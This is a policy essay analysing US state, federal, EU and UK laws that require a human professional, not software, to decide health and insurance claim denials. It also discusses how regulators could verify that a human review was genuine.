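California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. The professional must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The amended statute also requires the insurer to give the treating provider the responsible professional's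 name and direct telephone number, so a lawyer would know whom to question.

The table compares the Medicare rule with the laws of California and seven other states. The entries for Iowa, Georgia and Utah rely mainly on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), and the entries for Indiana rely mainly on a law firm's analysis republished by Mondaq. The entries for Texas, Nebraska and Washington follow the texts the legislatures passed.

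| Rule | Who must decide a denial | Independent judgment | Records and disclosure | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule and guidance | A doctor or other suitable health professional must review it | Not in those words, but the patient's own condition must decide | Specific reasons to the patient | CMS | January 2024; guidance February 2024 |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or competent professional | Software may not "supplant" the provider's decision | Reasons, criteria and a named professional; AI use in written policies | Departments of Managed Health Care and Insurance | January 1, 2025 |
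| Texas SB 815 | Software may not make it, "wholly or partly" | Not stated | Reasons, clinical basis, and the source of the criteria | Insurance commissioner | September 1, 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Physician, or a clinical peer if the requester isn't a physician | Not stated; AI may not be the sole basis | Reasons to the provider; AI use to patients, providers, regulator and public | Department of Insurance | January 1, 2026 |
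| Iowa HF 2635 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Not stated; AI may not be the sole basis | Reasons and criteria; reviewer's qualifications to the provider | Insurance commissioner | July 1, 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or health professional | Must consider the individual case; AI may not be the sole means | Credentials of the supervising clinician; share of denials aided by AI | Insurance commissioner | June 11, 2026, with some parts in 2027 |
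| Georgia SB 444 | A qualified person, with a clinical peer taking part | AI may not supersede the peer's judgment | No explicit duty to tell patients or providers about AI | Insurance commissioner | January 1, 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | An individual using medical judgment | Yes | AI use to the regulator and on the insurer's website | Insurance Department | January 1, 2027 |
| Indiana HB 1271 | A person must read the medical record before software alone downcodes a claim | Not stated | AI use in denying prior authorization or downcoding | Department of Insurance | Enacted March 4, 2026 |

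(To downcode a claim is to pay for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed.)

The common phrase "sole basis" is weaker than it looks. If a doctor reads only the program's recommendation and clicks "deny," the insurer that employs her could argue that the denial had two bases, the recommendation and her agreement with it. A court might well reject this argument, as Judge Drozd rejected a similar one about PxDx.

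Texas seems stricter, because its legislature barred software from making a denial even "partly." An earlier draft, *S.B. No. 815*, would also have barred software from suggesting, recommending, or helping to make a denial. Lawmakers removed those words, so an insurer can argue that software may still recommend a denial to its doctors. A patient could reply that if the doctor simply accepts the recommendation, the software has partly made the decision. The final law also permits software for "administrative support" and fraud detection, and an insurer might describe a program that summarizes medical records as administrative support.

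Utah comes closest to requiring reviewers to think for themselves. They must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Arizona passed a similar rule in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). But a nurse or doctor who has seen the software's estimate can be anchored by it and still sincerely believe her judgment is independent.

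Georgia's wording is even less specific. A second Mondaq analysis quotes the requirement that a clinical peer, a professional in a relevant field, "participates" in the review, but the analysis doesn't explain how much participation is enough. Indiana sets a lower standard for who can be the reviewer, allowing any employee or contractor, but it specifically requires that person to review the medical record.

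These laws mostly concern health care. Florida homeowners have questioned how insurers denied hurricane claims, and the state's House Bill 527 would have barred insurers from denying claims solely on the output of AI. Its sponsor, Hillary Cassell, called it a bill about "accountability and restoring confidence" (Sczesny, 2025, *Florida bill aims to restore policyholder confidence amid AI concerns*). It died in committee in March 2026. In New Jersey, Assembly bill A5494 would stop AI from making the final decision to deny a home, auto or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). The maximum penalty is less than a third of what the homeowner with the leaking pipe claimed, so it might not be enough on its own to discourage an insurer from denying large claims automatically. The bill could also allow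 software to do everything before the final decision.

### Why software may approve but a person must deny

Most of these laws let software approve a request but allow only a person to deny it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) explicitly lets algorithms "process and approve" requests but prohibits them from denying care as medically unnecessary without human review.

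The main reason is that wrongful approvals and wrongful denials affect different people. If the software wrongly approves a request, the patient gets the treatment her doctor recommended, and the insurer bears most of the cost. She may go without care if the software wrongly denies it. Automation also helps patients most when it approves requests, since they get an answer in seconds.

Lawmakers have given other reasons. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) reports that Senator Tina Orwall, the sponsor of Washington's law, said only physicians should deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm. But physicians signed the PxDx denials, and her law also lets other licensed professionals deny care. A stronger reason, from a quotation published by the Office of Senator Becker, who wrote California's law, is that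 an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's medical history and needs. This fits the finding that people add most when they have relevant facts the software lacks.

In *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that AI can far exceed human accuracy, but warned that AI can hide bias behind "mathematical neutrality." Human review addresses that concern only if the reviewer can recognize the bias, which is hard to do one file at a time. The California Medical Association, whose members earn more when insurers deny fewer claims, sponsored the bill. That interest helps explain why the laws specify the reviewer's profession in more detail than the reviewer's work, though it is no reason to reject the rule.

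The rule also changes which cases people see. If software approves 80 of 100 requests, the reviewer receives only the other 20, and she may treat the fact that they reached her as a sign that something is wrong with them. An insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling her which ones.

California forbids software to "delay" care for medical reasons as well as deny it. A program that approves some requests immediately and sends others to a reviewer for four days has arguably delayed the second group. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant to prohibit this, because the approve-or-refer system works this way and California gives insurers up to five business days for ordinary requests. But an insurer could wear down patients by employing too few reviewers. Nebraska addresses this by treating a request as approved if the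 reviewing company misses the deadline.

Germany's data protection act likewise allows fully automated decisions on insurance claims when the insurer grants the request, but it permits automated refusals only in narrower circumstances, with a right to human intervention.

### Patients the state laws don't reach

ERISA limits these laws more than their own wording does. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most workers with employer coverage belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays claims from its own money, and that ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance law. Drozd's ruling that ERISA doesn't preempt California's statute doesn't help these workers, because the exception for state insurance laws doesn't extend to self-funded plans.

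ERISA requires a "full and fair" review, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. Under the department's existing rules, a person who took no part in the first denial, and who doesn't report to whoever made it, must decide an appeal to a self-funded plan without deferring to that denial. If the case depends on medical judgment, that person must consult a suitable health professional. Federal law is much less specific about who must make the first decision. The Labor Department has tested the point once, when it accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without considering each one. The parties settled and set up a fund for patients, so no court ruled on what ERISA requires.

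State laws also generally don't govern Medicare Advantage, for the reasons Judge Tunheim gave in *Lokken*. Patients on Medicaid have uneven protection. Federal rules require that "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision by a Medicaid managed care company to deny a service, but they don't mention software. Washington State's lawmakers wrote that they hoped to extend their law to these companies as soon as feasible.

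KFF points out that many state laws cover only medical judgments. An insurer that refuses to cover a treatment on the grounds that the plan excludes it may not need a clinician's review, even if a program misapplied the exclusion.

#### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare is also testing AI review. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies have reviewed requests in six states since January 2026 for a short list of services, including implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees. Like the state laws, CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a service doesn't qualify for payment.

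However, CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) forbids paying a reviewing company according to its volume of denials, and paying by savings creates much the same incentive. CMS can adjust the payments for quality, which may restrain the companies, but outsiders can't judge whether it does without information about the tools and the denials. KFF notes that attempts to get information about the tools have already led to litigation. Texas and Washington are among the six states, but their new laws don't protect patients in the federal program.

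#### Federal moves against state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried but failed to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget law. In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy, and in 2026 the administration asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" ones. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* correctly argues that an executive order can't override these state laws by itself. However, the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

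Congress could override state AI laws, but those on claims review would be among the harder ones to override. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute normally overrides a state's insurance regulation only if the statute specifically concerns insurance. The administration's proposal would also leave states some of their traditional powers, including general consumer protection. And a state could drop any mention of AI from its law and require a doctor to make each denial, as California did before 2024.

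### European and British rules

EU law focuses on the rights of the person affected rather than the reviewer's profession. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a substantial insurance claim would normally qualify. A company may still automate such a decision if the contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law permits it. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

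The law protects health data more strictly. To let software alone decide a claim from someone's medical records, an insurer needs that person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The word "solely" raises the same problem as "sole basis" in the American laws. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

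#### When a score counts as the decision

The EU Court of Justice considered an earlier step in the process in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA said that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, perform or end a contract. Otherwise the customer could be left without an explanation, because the bank would have to provide one but might not understand the score, and the agency that did understand it would have no obligation to her.

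Suppose an outside company gives an insurer fraud scores, and the insurer's adjusters refuse 97 of every 100 claims that score above 0.70. The score could then count as the decision even though an adjuster signed each refusal. If the adjusters refused only 20 of the 100 after investigating, it probably would not. The court set no percentage, so nobody can confidently classify most real cases. It is also less clear how the ruling applies to an insurer that calculates the score itself, because the court was worried that when two companies were involved, neither would be held responsible. But the insurer's adjusters could rely just as heavily on an in-house score.

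#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer than most laws to describing what a reviewer needs. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

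These duties concern what the reviewer is able to do, so a benefits agency could train its staff well, give them an override button and still have them sign every refusal within seconds. When lawmakers think the stakes justify it, they can evidently specify what reviewers must do, as the Act does in one situation. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

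Few private insurance claims would benefit anyway, because the European Commission interprets the high-risk list as excluding them. The list does cover public benefits, but lawmakers have postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027.

#### The UK's 2025 Act

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of Article 22, but it also defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now make most such decisions without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, provided they tell the person and let her respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use health data remain more restricted. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

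The Act doesn't define "meaningful." It requires anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, produced the decision. It also lets ministers make regulations specifying what kinds of involvement do or don't count. Such regulations could settle this difficult question, but they could also set a standard that insurers can easily meet.

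### What would count as a review

California's statute lists eleven requirements for the software, including that it not harm patients "directly or indirectly," but describes the reviewer's task in little more than a sentence. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats the statute's requirements and explains the federal ban on discrimination, but sets no standard for how a doctor should review a file. Almost every other law also lacks such a standard.

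Some state bills have tried to define what a human reviewer must do. A Pennsylvania bill would require the reviewer to examine the clinical records, document an assessment and judge independently of the AI. Legislators had set it aside as of May 2026. A Louisiana bill would have required a physician to review all the medical records and sign each denial, but the state senate withdrew it that month.

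To enforce such a duty, regulators would need evidence of what the reviewer did. Five kinds of evidence are available, but an insurer could produce each of them without a real review.

Any sensible minimum review time would have ruled out Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial. At five minutes each, its 300,000 denials would have taken about 25,000 hours rather than 100. But recorded time doesn't prove that a doctor reviewed a file, because she can leave it open while she answers email or open ten at once. Five minutes is also too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a 400-page hospital record. Recorded time can still help regulators catch the worst cases, provided they see the time for each file rather than an average.

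Indiana's law comes closest to requiring reviewers to open the patient's file. Computer logs can prove whether someone opened it, but not whether the reviewer read it. A program could also open each record automatically, and the log might look the same. Language models make the rule harder to apply, because a doctor may read only a generated summary, which can omit the fact that matters. A better rule would require the reviewer to open the treating doctor's latest notes rather than a summary of them.

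A reviewer's override rate, the share of proposed denials she reverses, means little unless somebody knows how often the software errs. A reviewer who reverses 20 of 1,000 proposed denials may have caught every mistake if only 20 were wrong, but she missed at least 180 if 200 were wrong. Managers could also raise the rate by telling staff to reverse a few low-cost claims each week. Never disagreeing across tens of thousands of varied cases is stronger evidence of poor review, because medical judgments are rarely that uniform. Washington will collect data on the share of denials that AI aided, which would help regulators decide where to look, but not on how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

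Most of the laws require the insurer to explain a denial, but software can write the explanation, and a reviewer can paste the same paragraph into every file. Written reasons are better evidence of human review if the reviewer writes them before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and if they answer the treating doctor's strongest point. For the woman with the broken hip, the reviewer would have to explain why she could go home despite the fall. A language model could write that explanation too, so the insurer would also have to keep drafts and show who wrote them.

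**Protection from discipline.** Nebraska forbids rewarding or punishing a reviewer for the number of denials she issues or upholds. This protection is valuable but narrow. It doesn't mention targets for speed, like the ones Debby Day described at Cigna, or for keeping patients' stays close to a prediction, as the families allege in *Lokken*. A company could argue that such a target wasn't based on the number of denials, even if staff could meet it only by denying more. And a reviewer who has no fear of discipline may still agree with the software out of habit or fatigue.

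Combining the five would make cheating harder, since faking patient-specific reasons, realistic reading times and plausible disagreements takes some effort. If any of them became a safe harbor, meaning a step that protects the insurer from liability once it has complied, companies would design the work around that step. Courts and regulators should treat these records as evidence, and leave the insurer to explain a pattern such as doctors opening every file but changing no decisions.

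A more direct test would be to plant files containing known mistakes among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The regulator should choose the files, because an insurer could plant mistakes that are too easy to catch. The results would describe the reviewers as a group, so they couldn't prove that one of them read a particular patient's notes, but they would show whether the review could protect anyone. Several states already let regulators audit these systems and could try this test.

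### Review of every denial, or on request

Doing all of this for every denial is expensive. European and British law takes a different approach to many automated decisions, letting software decide and requiring human review when someone asks for it. The value of this approach depends on how many people ask for a review.

Few people appeal denials in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, plans denied about 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the plans at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. That amounts to about 93 full or partial reversals for every 1,000 denials. In the plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials.

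Reviewing only the appeals looks surprisingly efficient on the Medicare figures. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, reviewing 115 appeals would correct 93 wrongful denials. Reviewers who examined all 1,000 denials and caught 40% of the wrongful ones, the invented rate used earlier, would correct more than 93 only if at least 233 of the 1,000 were wrongful.

The comparison makes review on request look better than it is. Medicare Advantage plans must already have a professional review each medical denial, so these appeals are a second review. Without the first, there might be far more wrongful denials, and nobody knows what share of those patients would appeal. Appeals also give the second reviewer more evidence, such as records missing from the first review and a letter from the treating doctor. The reversal rate may be high partly because the first reviewer never had the right documents,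 in which case a phone call before the denial could have achieved the same result sooner.

To appeal, an older patient recovering from surgery has to understand the letter, meet the deadline and believe the appeal is worth the trouble. People with a determined relative or a well-staffed doctor's office probably appeal more, so review on request may protect them best. As Schwarcz complains, people who accept a wrongful denial get no human attention. A Hawaii Legislature bill includes a similar finding, that safeguards should exist "at the point of initial denial, rather than only during appeals."

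The strongest reason for human review before a denial is that some harm can occur before an appeal is read. An insurer can refund the price of a blood test a month late with little harm, but a patient whose nursing care it wrongly ended may fall at home before anyone reads her appeal. It would make sense to require human review before any denial that interrupts or prevents care, and to rely more on review at the patient's request when only a small sum is at stake, as long as she can request it with a single phone call. California already makes a similar distinction. When an insurer reviews treatment in progress, it can't end that care until it has notified the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a plan for what the patient needs next.
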